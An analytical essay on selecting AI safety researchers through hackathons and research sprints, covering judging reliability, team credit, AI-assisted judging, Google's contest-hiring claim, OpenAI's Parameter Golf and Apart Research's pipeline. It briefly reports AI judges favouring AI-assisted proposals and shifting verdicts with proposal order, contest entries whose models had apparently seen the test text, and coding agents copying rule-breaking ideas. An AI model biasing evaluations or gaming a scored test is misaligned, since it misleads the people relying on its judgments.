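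Without such records, AI help can make weak and strong candidates look alike. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on its research-taste test averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of those graded "exceeds expectations". Streams ranked 12% of the flagged group and 47% of the "exceeds expectations" group. MATS could tell the two groups apart only because it had detected the misuse, and nobody knows how many other cases it missed. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS bans language models from every part of an application unless a particular test or form allows them. Sprint organisers would find such a ban almost impossible to enforce over a weekend, because teams work on their own laptops.

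If agents make the entries more alike, the ranking also becomes less reliable. Suppose half the variance in sprint scores comes from real differences between teams and half from noise in the judging. If agents halve the variance from real differences and the noise stays the same, the reliability of the scores falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If mentors' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the highest possible correlation between sprint scores and those ratings drops from 0.55 to 0.45.

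Preparation still helps. An experienced entrant can arrive with tested instructions for the agents, scripts that run several at once and a subscription that other teams can't afford. Organisers could reduce this advantage by giving every team the same agent and the same budget, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for their experts. They would learn less about how well people choose and set up their own tools, but scores would depend less on what each team could afford.

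## Judging, presentation and credit for team work

Two equally able teams with the same tools can still finish far apart, because the judges' decision depends on which qualities the organisers ask them to score, how much of each project they see, and how many judges score it.

### Criteria and weights

TECHNATION, a Canadian technology association, runs a 24-hour AI hackathon where teams submit a short video, a slide deck and their code. *COVID-19 Datathon Based on Deidentified Governmental Data* (Peleg, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 48-hour event that was closer to research. Israel's Ministry of Health gave 18 teams health data and asked for help with policy questions, such as how to manage the pandemic among schoolchildren. The table compares the two events with the April 2026 biosecurity sprint that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe.

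| | TECHNATION's product hackathon | COVID-19 datathon | AI × Biosecurity sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work or method | 30% | 25% | "Rigor" |
| Novelty | 20% | 20% | "Novelty" |
| Impact | 25% | 15% | "Impact" |
| Presentation | 25% | 5% | "Clarity of presentation" |
| Other | None | 35% (ease of implementation 15%, overall impression 15%, potential for further work with the team 5%) | None |
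| What judges get | Video of 3 to 5 minutes, slides, code | Talk of 7.5 minutes, then questions | Short report, with code and data where relevant |

Presentation is worth 25% of the score at the product hackathon and 5% at the datathon. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give no weights for the sprint's four criteria, but if all four count equally, clarity is also worth 25%. Apart's criteria vary between events. An earlier Apart hackathon on the security of AI agents had three criteria (progress on the topic, contribution to AI safety, and methodology) and did not score presentation separately.

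Published weights can mislead, because a criterion affects the ranking only if judges give different teams different scores on it. Suppose methodology counts for 25% of the total and clarity for 5%, but on a five-point scale the standard deviation of scores is 0.2 for methodology and 1 for clarity. Scoring one standard deviation above average on either criterion adds 0.05 points to a team's total, so the two affect the ranking equally. *XR Hackathon Going Online* (2022) describes a small virtual-reality contest where scores on three criteria had standard deviations of only 0.16 to 0.21. The judges said afterwards that these criteria were redundant, too general or too easy to meet.

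A good presentation can also raise a team's scores on the other criteria. At the datathon, each policy question had three judges, who heard five to seven teams and chose two finalists. A panel of six then picked three winners. Judges could give credit for a method only if the speaker explained it in the 7.5-minute talk or in answer to questions. The organisers seem to have known that the talk mattered more than its 5% weight suggested, because they provided a presentation workshop and five presentation mentors.

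### What judges say they reward

JetBrains' *How to Win a Hackathon* collects advice from judges at an event the software company ran in 2026. The author, who watched the teams for two days, thinks a few minutes of presenting decided most of the winners, and that a strong project with a confusing demonstration loses to a simpler one the judges understand. One judge wanted to see something working within about 90 seconds. Another thought a good demonstration mattered more than reliable, high-quality code. These are opinions offered as tips to future entrants, and nobody checked them against the scores.

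Some of the advice would be terrible in research. One judge told teams to "mock everything you can", meaning to replace slow or unfinished parts of a product with prepared data so that the demo runs smoothly. This is a normal shortcut in a product demo, especially if the team is open about it, as another judge recommended, but a research team that filled in its results this way would be committing fraud.

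Other events are just as short of time. HACC, Hawaii's annual code challenge, gives each team six minutes and strongly encourages teams to send someone to pitch training. *Unvibe Hackathons*, an ETHGlobal project page by someone who judged over 1,000 hackathon entries in a year, describes exhausted judges who wish they had more time for each one.

Research sprints avoid part of this problem, because a nervous speaker can still write a clear report and a judge can reread a confusing paragraph. But if 40 judges share 100 entries and three of them read each one, every judge must read seven or eight reports. At 20 minutes each, that is about two and a half hours of unpaid or low-paid work, and 20 minutes isn't enough to check the code behind four to eight pages of results.

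Judges have so little time for checking that they have to rely on entrants to be candid. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, written for a 2026 contest on the platform AIcrowd, ask entrants to disclose how much of their code and text came from language models and to label explanations they haven't verified as guesswork. If the judges notice dubious claims without such a caveat, they may skip the entry. A sprint could easily adopt this rule, which would reward candor, a habit that matters in research.

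### How often experts agree

*TASTE*, published in August 2026, has the best available figures on how far experienced people agree about AI safety research. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 short proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, spending about six minutes on it, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that partners couldn't raise the figure simply by persuading each other.

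Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues dropped ties, where someone scored both proposals the same, so people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The 53% could be chance, since it comes from 328 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for the 68% is at least 12 points because it comes from only 58 comparisons.

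The increase can't all be attributed to discussion. Agreement after discussion was 49% across judgments at all confidence levels. Among strongly confident judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons, that could easily be chance. Only about a fifth of the judgments after discussion were strongly confident, so a contest that relied on them would lack usable judgments on most of its entries.

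Researchers agreed more often when the difference between two proposals was large. For proposals on different questions, again after discussion and with strong confidence, they agreed 64% of the time overall but 79% of the time when the first researcher's scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues' estimate of 77% for their finished benchmark also depends on this two-point gap.

They recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. About a third arose because someone misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. More time and clearer writing might prevent many of these. But 44% arose because the researchers expected different experimental results or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Careful reading won't remove those disagreements, and it's not obvious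 that they should be removed.

Sprint judges score finished reports, and they might agree more about those than about proposals. Judges can probably settle whether a report's results support its claims more easily than whether an idea is promising. The proposals in *TASTE* were also rather alike (nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3), and sprint entries may vary more. But a report is many times longer than a 280-word proposal, so a hurried judge could miss more. An organiser could test this by giving the same 30 reports to two separate panels and comparing the rankings. The test would take few resources, and no sprint organiser seems to have published such a comparison.

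### What more judges can fix

Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's opinion. Let r be the correlation between two judges' scores for the same entries. A share r of the variation in one judge's scores then reflects something the judges have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is particular to that judge. Averaging k judges leaves the common part alone and divides the rest by k, so the reliability of the average is

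r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, the combined score of three judges has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. The square root of that, 0.75, is the highest validity the score could have, even against a perfectly measured outcome. Against mentors' ratings with a reliability of 0.6, the maximum is 0.58.

The 0.3 is an assumption, but *TASTE* gives some idea of what is plausible. If scores follow a bell curve, two judges put a random pair of entries in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so an r of 0.3 means 60% agreement. The 53% and 68% in *TASTE* correspond to an r of about 0.1 and a little over 0.5. The table gives the reliability for these three values, with the highest possible validity in brackets.

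| Judges per entry | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (0.32) | 0.30 (0.55) | 0.50 (0.71) |
| 3 | 0.25 (0.50) | 0.56 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 6 | 0.40 (0.63) | 0.72 (0.85) | 0.86 (0.93) |
| 10 | 0.53 (0.73) | 0.81 (0.90) | 0.91 (0.95) |

In a sprint with 100 entries, three judges for each and an r of 0.3, a huge panel of similar judges would prefer the second-placed entry to the winner about 39% of the time, and the tenth-placed entry to the winner about 18% of the time. A programme that invites the winner and ignores the runner-up is therefore acting on very little evidence. The difference between the top ten and the middle of the field is much more reliable.

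Broad bands suit the limited precision of judging better than exact ranks do. *iGEM* (2023) describes a student contest in synthetic biology. Random panels of six judges, balanced for expertise, apply about 60 criteria to each team's written documentation, poster and talk. The panel decides on a medal for each team, and the best teams receive separate prizes. The medal might well be more useful than the prizes to someone reading an application.

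Adding judges can't correct a bias they all share. The formula counts anything the judges have in common as reliable, so if they all favour confident speakers or striking graphs, a panel of ten will very consistently measure a mixture of research quality and showmanship.

Organisers also have to collect the scores properly. In *Correcting the Midnight Summit Hackathon Scoring Process* (Lee), the organisers of a November 2025 blockchain hackathon with 48 entries admit that incomplete and inconsistent data from judges put some teams in the wrong order and kept some outstanding projects from advancing. They let the prizes stand and invited every team to a second contest. Lee doesn't explain the error in detail, but missing scores can easily cause errors like this. If a strict judge gives 6 out of 10 on average and a generous one gives 8, a team scored only by the strict judge starts two points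 behind a team scored only by the generous one. Organisers can adjust for each judge's average if the judges have scored enough of the same entries.

### One score for four people

Sprints usually score teams, but fellowships select individuals. Suppose a project's quality is the average of its members' abilities, which are independent and equally variable. The correlation between one member's ability and the project's quality is then 1/√n for a team of n people, or 0.71 for a pair and 0.5 for a team of four. If three judges' scores correlate at 0.3, their average score has a correlation of 0.75 with the project's quality. For a team of four, this lowers the correlation between one member's ability and the team's score to 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38, before allowing for speed, practice or a lucky choice of topic.

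In real teams, a project's quality can be stronger or weaker evidence of a member's ability than this model implies. Able people often team up with each other, and if members' abilities correlate at 0.3, the correlation between one member's ability and the project's quality rises from 0.5 to 0.69 in a team of four. Contributions can also be very unequal. If one person determines 70% of the project and the other three 10% each, the project's quality correlates at 0.97 with the leader's ability and at only 0.14 with each of the others'. A prize would then be excellent evidence about the leader and almost worthless as evidence about the rest, though all four would have the same certificate.

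Contribution statements are the easiest way to show who did what. Each team writes a few lines on who chose the question, designed the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report. Friends will credit each other generously, though, and sometimes everyone did work on everything. The code's history can help to check a statement, but it records whose account saved each change, which is weak evidence of who did the work when two people share a laptop or a coding agent.

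Short individual interviews are better, and practical if the programme limits them to the top entries. Talking to all 24 members of six winning teams for 15 minutes each takes six hours. The interviewer could ask each person why the team chose its control, which result surprised them and what they would do next. Someone who only made the slides or let an AI agent do the thinking will struggle to answer.

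Solo entries remove the problem of shared credit, but a person working alone has a quarter of the hours of a team of four and will probably rank lower. A programme that wants to compare individuals would have to rank solo entries separately or allow for the difference in hours when reading them. Sprints would also be a worse way to meet potential collaborators if everyone worked alone.

Research is team work, and someone who calms an argument or notices that a teammate is stuck is valuable in any research group. A contest that hides individual skill may therefore reveal something more relevant, but a single team score is a poor way to find such people, because it divides the credit for good cooperation among everyone, just as it does for good code. The University of Bristol's *Assessment Criteria and Judging* gives 20 of 100 points for effective teamwork in a student challenge, based on feedback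 from mentors and a question during the team's talk. Mentors who watched the team are probably the best source on this, and a programme could ask them about individuals.

Repeated sprints with different teammates would also help. Under the same simple assumptions, the correlation between a person's ability and the average quality of their projects rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if they enter three sprints with entirely new teammates each time, but stays at 0.5 if they keep the same team.

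### AI-assisted judging

Some organisers now use AI agents for checks that judges have no time to do. Devfolio's *How we built an AI hackathon judge while preserving human taste* describes a system that the hackathon platform tried at an event called Push to Prod. An agent reads a team's description of its project and checks each claim against the code. It writes a report that cites specific files and lines, and a cheaper model turns the report into scores. Human judges can inspect the evidence, override the scores and choose the winners.

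When a team's pitch doesn't match its code, the agent lowers the score and cites the lines responsible. Devfolio's examples combine details from several real entries. In one, a team claimed that its product kept each customer's data separate, but the code checked only that a user was logged in, and some operations bypassed even that check. The agent cut the technical score from 8 to 5. In another, the "custom architecture" was a standard language model that anyone can download, so the agent cut the originality score from 7 to 4. The agent can also find work that a team undersold. It gave a modestly described meeting summariser 9 out of 10 because the code did considerably more than summarise.

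An agent like this could be very useful in research sprints. By comparing the scoring script with the report, it has a good chance of catching errors like the one in the earlier honesty warning example, where the script counted refusals as correct answers. It could also check whether the numbers in a table match the saved results and whether the team ran the control it describes. Devfolio, which is developing the agent as a product, publishes no figures on how often the agent misses or invents discrepancies. It does report that searching in the wrong place is a main type of failure.

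AI models do much worse when asked which research is better. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of 19 models on *TASTE*, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Norman (2026) warns that raw agreement makes AI judges look more skilful than they are, because some of it is luck. Correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points on one widely used test. With chance at 50%, a similar correction turns Fable 5's 60% into 0.20 and the human estimate of 77% into 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

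AI judges may also favour AI-assisted work. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, some of which used AI. Human reviewers rated the two groups about equally, but GPT-4.1 gave systematically higher scores to the AI-assisted proposals. Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human scores in absolute terms, but it ranked the proposals differently, and prizes depend on the ranking. The two groups of teams mostly worked on different questions, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and an organiser would have to test a newer one before trusting it.

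An AI judge's rankings depend heavily on what it gets to read. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) tested four AI judges on 517 attempts at programming problems. When the judges received the full text of a problem instead of just its identifier, they were clearly better at recognising correct programs, and their new rankings correlated at only 0.26 with the old ones. A hackathon organiser could get quite different winners depending on whether the AI judge is given the report, the code or both.

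Human judges can rank an AI-written proposal in the middle of a professional field without suspecting that AI wrote it. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship, against proposals by professional researchers. The selectors weren't told, and nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other 37th out of 74. The team had picked these two from 40 that the AI system produced, so the result is weak evidence about its typical output.

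The Unvibe project would use a language model to remove weak entries before human judges see any. This saves the most time, but it also makes mistakes hardest to notice, because nobody reads the rejected entries. If a sprint is partly meant to find people whom the usual filters miss, its organisers should at least have someone read a random sample of the rejected entries.

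## What companies have learned from hiring through contests

Companies were hiring through contests long before AI safety programmes tried it, and the biggest companies employ enough people to check how those hires turned out. The best-known result, from Google, seemed to be evidence against hiring this way.

### Google and the contest winners

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who was a research director at Google, said in a talk that the company had used machine learning to find out what predicted good performance among its employees. He was surprised to learn that winning programming contests counted against a person. He explained that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while people do better in the job if they go slowly, reflect and make sure things are right. Programmers repeated the story for years, and some concluded that companies shouldn't hire contest winners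 at all.

According to Bartholomew Furrow's *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, a team at Google built a model in the mid-2000s that gave each feature of an employee a positive or negative score. The score for taking part in programming contests was negative. Furrow, a former engineering lead of Google's own contest, Code Jam, thinks this result shows very little.

Furrow mainly objects that Google had relied too much on contests when hiring. This can make the contest stars it hires weaker than their colleagues, as in the earlier example of an employer who hires on the sum of two skills. As evidence, Furrow says Google took him on as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam.

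*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* simulates hiring from a pool of applicants in which contest skill has a slight positive correlation with job performance. If the employer hires perfectly, the correlation among those hired is still positive, at almost 0.2. If the employer gives contests too much weight, the correlation becomes negative. Real employers have only imperfect measures, and should give some positive weight to any that correlates with performance. A negative correlation among employees is therefore a reason to give contests less weight in hiring, but not to ignore them.

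Furrow also objects that the winner of the TopCoder Open, a major international contest, got the same label as someone who had lost an easy regional round. So the model can't have measured the effect of winning, which was what Norvig talked about. Grouping winners with losers would normally shrink a difference rather than reverse it, but people who list a poor finish on a CV may be weaker candidates in other ways.

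The third problem is that a single feature's score means little when features are correlated. Suppose a model adds 10 points for a degree from a top computer science department and subtracts 3 for contests. If contest entrants are 50 percentage points more likely to have such a degree, they still score 2 points higher on average (0.5 × 10 − 3). Someone who looked only at the −3 would conclude that they score lower. Furrow also remembers that senior engineers attacked the study when the team presented it and that the project ended soon afterwards, but he labels this part hearsay.

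Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote that the correlation had existed in a small initial dataset and went away when Google gathered more data. He concluded that someone who collects data on many rare events will find a few spurious correlations, "about which you can make up a story".

Suppose a company rates 1,000 employees and checks 100 rare traits, each shared by 20 people and none related to performance. By chance, the average rating of 20 people will typically differ from the company's average by about 0.22 standard deviations, and the largest of the 100 differences will usually be around 0.6. Someone who tested only that trait would call the result highly significant. If the company later rates 60 more people with the trait and they turn out to be average, the difference for all 80 falls to 0.15.

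Norvig's correction also weakens Furrow's main objection. If Google had relied too much on contests, the negative correlation among its employees would have been real, and more data should have confirmed it, unless Google had changed how it hired in the meantime. The correlation disappeared, which suggests it was mostly chance. The two accounts aren't fully consistent, since a project that ended soon after its first presentation is unlikely to have gathered much more data, though another team at Google may have done so.

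The original claim now has little support. Google apparently found no lasting relationship, in either direction, between contests and job performance among people it had already hired. Neither Norvig's correction nor Furrow's reply gives a sample size or a correlation, so outsiders can't tell how large a relationship the data could have missed. As with any study of people already selected, contest results could still have been a useful signal among applicants. Norvig may still be right that habits of speed hurt people in some jobs, but the negative relationship he was trying to explain did not hold up.

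### How Parameter Golf worked

From 18 March to 30 April 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf to look for junior researchers. Entrants had to train the best small language model they could. The terms OpenAI published at launch limited the model's weights and training code to 16 MB in total, and training to ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI scored each model on how well it predicted text it hadn't trained on, measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text. Lower scores were better, and the simple model OpenAI provided as a starting point scored 1.2244.

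OpenAI hoped that the tight limits would bring out creativity. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Sherry in an interview for Inc. magazine (*Want a Job at OpenAI?*) that he thought a creative person could learn the technical side of machine learning more easily than a technical expert could learn to think unconventionally. Will DePue, an OpenAI researcher who had dropped out of college, wanted entrants to try "weird and interesting and exciting things".

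Sherry wrote that the reward was a full-time job, but under the terms, the leaderboard was "for entertainment purposes only" and any opportunities were at OpenAI's discretion, regardless of rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that the best entrants might get job interviews, and that OpenAI hoped to recruit a few junior researchers in June, including students and Olympiad winners.

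The contest's documentation, copied in Mintlify's *What is Parameter Golf?* (2026), justifies the approach by noting that many OpenAI researchers first distinguished themselves in elite mathematics and programming competitions. This is weak evidence, because a company that looks for medallists will employ many of them whether or not medals predict good research.

More than 1,000 people submitted more than 2,000 entries to the Parameter Golf contest, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The cloud company Runpod offered up to $1 million in computing credits, in grants of $25, $500 and $1,000. Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reports that entrants used $249,550 of the credits. If renting one GPU costs $3 an hour, a full ten-minute training run on eight GPUs costs $4, so the smallest grant pays for 6 runs and the largest for 250. Someone with 250 runs has a large advantage unrelated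 to research ability. But the credits did let in people who couldn't have paid for any runs.

### What the leaderboard measured

Entrants submitted their code in public, and anyone could build on it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Parameter Golf* that the best verified score had fallen to 1.058 by the deadline, 13.6% below the starting point. Nearly two thirds of that improvement came in the first five days. One of the largest early gains, 0.032, came from giving the model more of the preceding text before each prediction during testing, without changing the model itself. In the last eight days, the record fell by only 0.006.

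Since each record built on earlier ones, a low final score depended a lot on when someone entered. The person who found the gain of 0.032 contributed five times as much as everyone in the last eight days, but would rank below any latecomer who copied all the earlier work and improved it slightly. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by checking that each entry on its record leaderboard had beaten the previous record when it came in. Even then, the size of an improvement isn't a fair measure of ability, because the people who started first got the easy improvements.

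Paudel and Sheshappanavar also compared entries that used each of 84 techniques with entries that didn't. Many techniques seemed to help a lot, but among the 429 best entries nearly all of these gains shrank to about zero or became slightly negative. This was because good entrants had copied the same methods and the first comparison had mostly been between late entries and early ones. The clearest exception was a decades-old method, used in only about 5% of the best entries, that mixes the language model's predictions with counts of which short sequences tend to follow one another. These comparisons can't prove what caused the gains, but they suggest that a recruiter would learn little from a list of the techniques in an entry. Comparing the entry with the code it started from would be more useful, and the public record makes that possible.

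Coding agents made the copying easier. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of entrants mentioned using them. The terms excluded entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", but OpenAI evidently didn't apply this to coding agents, and it welcomed that they let more people take part. Agents also produced many entries that made small changes to the leading ones. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it.

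On some days, OpenAI received hundreds of entries, more than its staff could inspect, so they built an AI tool to flag suspicious ones for human review. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded from their analysis 48 entries whose scores were so good that the models had probably seen the test text. An entrant who copies an invalid method without noticing has failed at the kind of checking that matters most when working with agents, but the contest revealed this only when a reviewer caught the mistake.

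By the end of the contest, an AI system could compete near the top without a person supplying the ideas. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that was given the leaderboard's solutions up to 27 April, when the best score was 1.0611. The system found a new way to reduce the accuracy lost in compressing the model's weights and reached 1.0600. A rival system went over the size limit. AI systems have improved considerably since then, and in a similar contest today, a high rank could reflect an entrant's agents and budget more than their own ability. Anthropic had to redesign a take-home test for much the same reason.

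### Six weeks and an objective score

Parameter Golf differed from a research sprint in two important ways. A computer calculated its main score, and OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, so the result didn't depend on which three judges read it. Entrants also had six weeks rather than a weekend, which was long enough for someone to fail, come back with another idea and leave a public history of both attempts. But six weeks of unpaid work favours people with a lot of free time, and someone with a demanding job or small children might drop out for reasons unrelated to persistence.

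An objective score can still contain errors. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe how the evaluation mishandled the beginnings of documents, which was still distorting scores in the final phase. An automated score also requires the organiser to define the goal in advance. Entrants on the record leaderboard already had a number to lower and had to decide how, whereas a sprint team has to decide what is worth finding out.

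OpenAI ran a second track for experimental entries, which it judged more on whether the approach was technically interesting than on the score. It picked 15 favourites, and the three it liked best weren't necessarily the best performers. This track was closer to what DePue had hoped to see. It also relied on human judgment again, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its reviewers agreed.

OpenAI concluded that contests like this can reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence". The claim about persistence is believable, given how long the contest ran. The claim about taste is harder to assess. Many entries were small changes to other people's work, and OpenAI's own researchers decided which of the rest were interesting, so the contest partly tested whether an entrant's taste matched theirs. That might be useful to know about a future colleague, but it doesn't show that the person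 will choose good research projects.

OpenAI doesn't say how many entrants it interviewed or hired, and no figure seems to have come out since. Anyone who joined in the planned June round would have been there only about six months by December 2026, which is early to judge a researcher. OpenAI's verdict so far covers the quality of the entries, and nobody outside the company can compare it with how the entrants did in the job.

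### Zup Innovation's ten hires

In *Affirmative Hackathon for Software Developers with Disabilities*, Rocha, Davila and colleagues (2025) describe a ten-day online hiring event that the Brazilian software company Zup Innovation held in the second half of 2024. Zup wanted more diverse teams, and Brazilian law also requires companies with more than 100 employees to hire a certain share of people with disabilities. Several of the researchers worked for Zup, and one of them coordinated the event.

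Zup received 211 applications. It rejected 132 because they came from people who hadn't declared a disability, lacked the required technical knowledge or already worked there. The other 79 applicants could take a test with a bank of 60 questions on software engineering, and Zup admitted 50 of them. It divided them into ten teams, gave each team a problem and a mentor, and had its own technical staff judge the results. Ten participants got jobs as developers at Zup, and the company added another 146 people to its talent pool, a list of candidates for future openings.

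At least 106 of the 146 people in the pool never took part in the hackathon, because only 40 participants were left after the ten hires. If everyone in the pool had applied to the event, at most 29 of those 106 had reached the test stage, so at least 77 had failed the first check. The pool therefore came mainly from advertising the event, which Zup did through social media and 79 non-profit organisations. It may be valuable to a company that struggles to reach disabled developers, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a hackathon can pick out good ones.

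The ten hires are more relevant. They were one in five of the participants, a high rate for any selection process. But Rocha and colleagues don't report whether the ten came from the winning teams, how much weight Zup gave to their projects, or how the ten had scored on the knowledge test. Zup might have hired much the same people with the test and an interview. Rocha and colleagues also didn't follow anyone's career, beyond reporting that the ten were working on Zup's projects at the time of writing.

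Dropouts from the event are also hard to interpret. Only 26 of the 50 participants finished, and four of the ten teams never presented anything. One participant ended up almost alone after the rest of the team left, another complained that the team's mentor never appeared, and an autistic participant reported crises caused by poor accessibility and disrespect within the group. Some of those who left may have been as determined as those who stayed but ended up in worse teams, so an employer who treats finishing as a sign of persistence could misjudge them.

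### Hackathons inside companies

Many companies hold hackathons for their existing staff, where managers could in principle see what happens to participants afterwards. Yet Pe-Than and Nolte (2018) wrote in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* that little was known about the longer-term effects of such events. A list of participants who were later promoted wouldn't show whether the hackathon had helped, because the company would also need to know how many similar employees were promoted in the same period. Ambitious people may be more likely both to join a hackathon and to get promoted.

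*Innovation in Large-scale agile* (2021) reports interviews with people whose companies held hackathons while staff worked from home. The interviewees believed that participants learned new skills and became more marketable, and that hackathons gave the company an edge in recruitment. This edge is in attracting applicants rather than choosing between them, so a company known for enjoyable hackathons may get better applicants even if it ignores the results.

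### What vendors and sponsors count

Firms that organise hiring hackathons for other companies typically advertise how fast a client filled its vacancies, how little each hire cost and how many offers it made. A client can check these figures within weeks, and they matter to a company that needs staff, but none of them measures how well the new hires did their jobs.

Hiring through a hackathon can cost less per hire but more per successful hire. Suppose a company spends $6,000 on each hackathon hire and $8,000 on each ordinary hire. If half of the hackathon hires and four fifths of the ordinary hires do well, the company spends $12,000 for each successful hackathon hire and $10,000 for each successful ordinary one. These figures leave out the salaries and supervision of people who do badly, which usually cost far more than recruiting them did.

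Speed is just as ambiguous. A hackathon may be quicker because it gives the employer good evidence in a short time, or because the employer skips other checks. Furrow's single phone interview was quick, but Furrow thinks Google was relying too much on contests at the time. The number of offers depends partly on how strict the client is, so a vendor can cite a high number after an event where the client lowered its standards.

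Sponsors also have reasons besides hiring to pay for hackathons. UBC Sauder's *Hackathons can mean big business for tech companies* (2021) summarises research by David Clough, Tommy Pan Fang and Andy Wu on 1,302 developers and 167 hackathons. The researchers took the events from Devpost, which Falk and colleagues also used, and analysed the developers' code on GitHub to see whether they had adopted the sponsors' platforms, the tools and services that outside developers build on.

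Sponsoring a hackathon made developers significantly more likely to adopt the sponsor's platform. Developers were also more likely to adopt a platform if other participants had used it before, and they paid attention to the technology behind winning projects. Developers weren't randomly assigned to events, so some may have chosen a hackathon because they already liked the sponsor's products. Still, the importance of other participants suggests that much of the learning happened at the events.

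A company can therefore get a good return from a hackathon without hiring anyone. The popularity of corporate hackathons is poor evidence that they identify good employees, because companies would probably keep sponsoring them even if the winners were no better than the other entrants. Parameter Golf had several purposes too. OpenAI describes the contest's primary goal as letting people experience machine learning research, and Runpod had about 2,700 credit codes redeemed on its platform. The end of a contest also doesn't show that it failed as a way of hiring. According to Sherry, Google closed Code Jam in 2023 after many years, but it could have done so for many reasons.

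### Comparing contest hires with other hires

Of these cases, only Google's included a comparison of contest entrants with their colleagues, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. Neither OpenAI nor Zup has reported whether the people it found through a contest performed better or stayed longer than its other hires.

Zup's ten hires would be too few to answer the question anyway. If Zup compared their performance ratings with those of 200 other developers, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.64 standard deviations. The comparison might well miss an advantage of half a standard deviation, which would be large enough to matter to a manager. Reducing the margin to 0.3 would take about 55 hackathon hires. Retention figures would be just as imprecise. If eight of the ten stayed for a year, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

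Even a large comparison of contest hires with other hires could mislead if everyone had to pass the same interviews. Suppose three in ten ordinary applicants pass but only one in ten contest entrants do. Those who pass may perform equally well in the job, which would make the contest look as good as the usual route. But the company would have had to interview ten people for each contest hire and about three for each ordinary hire. Employers should therefore compare pass rates as well as later performance.

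An organization that hires through a contest should also ask whether it would have found the same people without one. Four of Zup's 50 participants had worked there before and 11 knew someone at the company, so some of them might have applied anyway. OpenAI wanted to reach self-taught people outside the usual channels. A contest could be worth running for that purpose even if its hires were only as good as other hires, as long as most of them would never have applied otherwise.

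A company with as many entrants as OpenAI had could test its ranking. It could interview the top 40 and another 40 chosen at random from the rest, without telling the interviewers which group each person was in. If half of the top group passed and only a fifth of the others did, the ranking would clearly have helped. If both groups passed at about the same rate, the company would have good reason to stop using rank to decide whom to interview. Passing an interview isn't the same as doing good research, but the company would have the results within weeks.

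## How AI safety organisations use sprint results

Zup hired ten people soon after a single contest. AI safety organisations tend to be more cautious about a weekend's work, and treat a good sprint result as a reason to assess someone for longer. Apart Research does this systematically.

### Apart's three stages

Everyone in Apart Research's programme starts with a 48-hour sprint. According to Apart, promising teams then spend four to six weeks in its Studio turning their idea into a research proposal, and some continue into a fellowship of four to six months. Fellows work part-time and try to publish a peer-reviewed paper as lead authors. Apart meets them every week and reviews their work at each of four steps. It drops people after the sprint and after the Studio so that it can spend more on those who remain.

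Apart Research uses the judges' reviews to choose whom to invite. In 2024, it told funders that it disregarded CVs and that its approach favoured teams "able to iterate fast", so it seems to be looking partly for speed. Other programmes use the rankings too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues planned to offer the top teams at the April 2026 biosecurity sprint either Apart's fellowship or a fast track into CBAI's.

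Sprints are cheap enough that they don't have to select people accurately. In November 2025, Apart put the cost of a new sprint at about $12,500 for 300 people, or $42 each, compared with about $1,000 for a Studio participant and $5,000 for a fellow. If Apart invites the wrong person to the Studio, it loses about $1,000 and finds out within weeks. The Studio also shows whether people keep working after the sprint weekend. In an early funding application, Apart listed poor selection of fellows as a risk and proposed judging candidates partly on a trial phase, so it apparently never thought a sprint was enough by itself.

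Apart has also run sprints about once a month, so a good researcher it rejects after a bad weekend can try again sooner than at most fellowships.

### How many people get through

Apart Research has published its totals at several points. The first column comes from its mid-2025 funding application, the middle one from the November 2025 appeal, and the last from its *About* page.

| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
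|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Reports or projects | Not given | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Placements at other organisations | 26 | 30 | Not given |

On the November 2025 figures, about 2% of participants became fellows (105 of 5,000) and 0.6% got a placement (30 of 5,000). Both rates are very rough because Apart doesn't say whether someone who enters three sprints counts as one participant or three. If it counts every entry and the average person entered twice, the true rates would be double.

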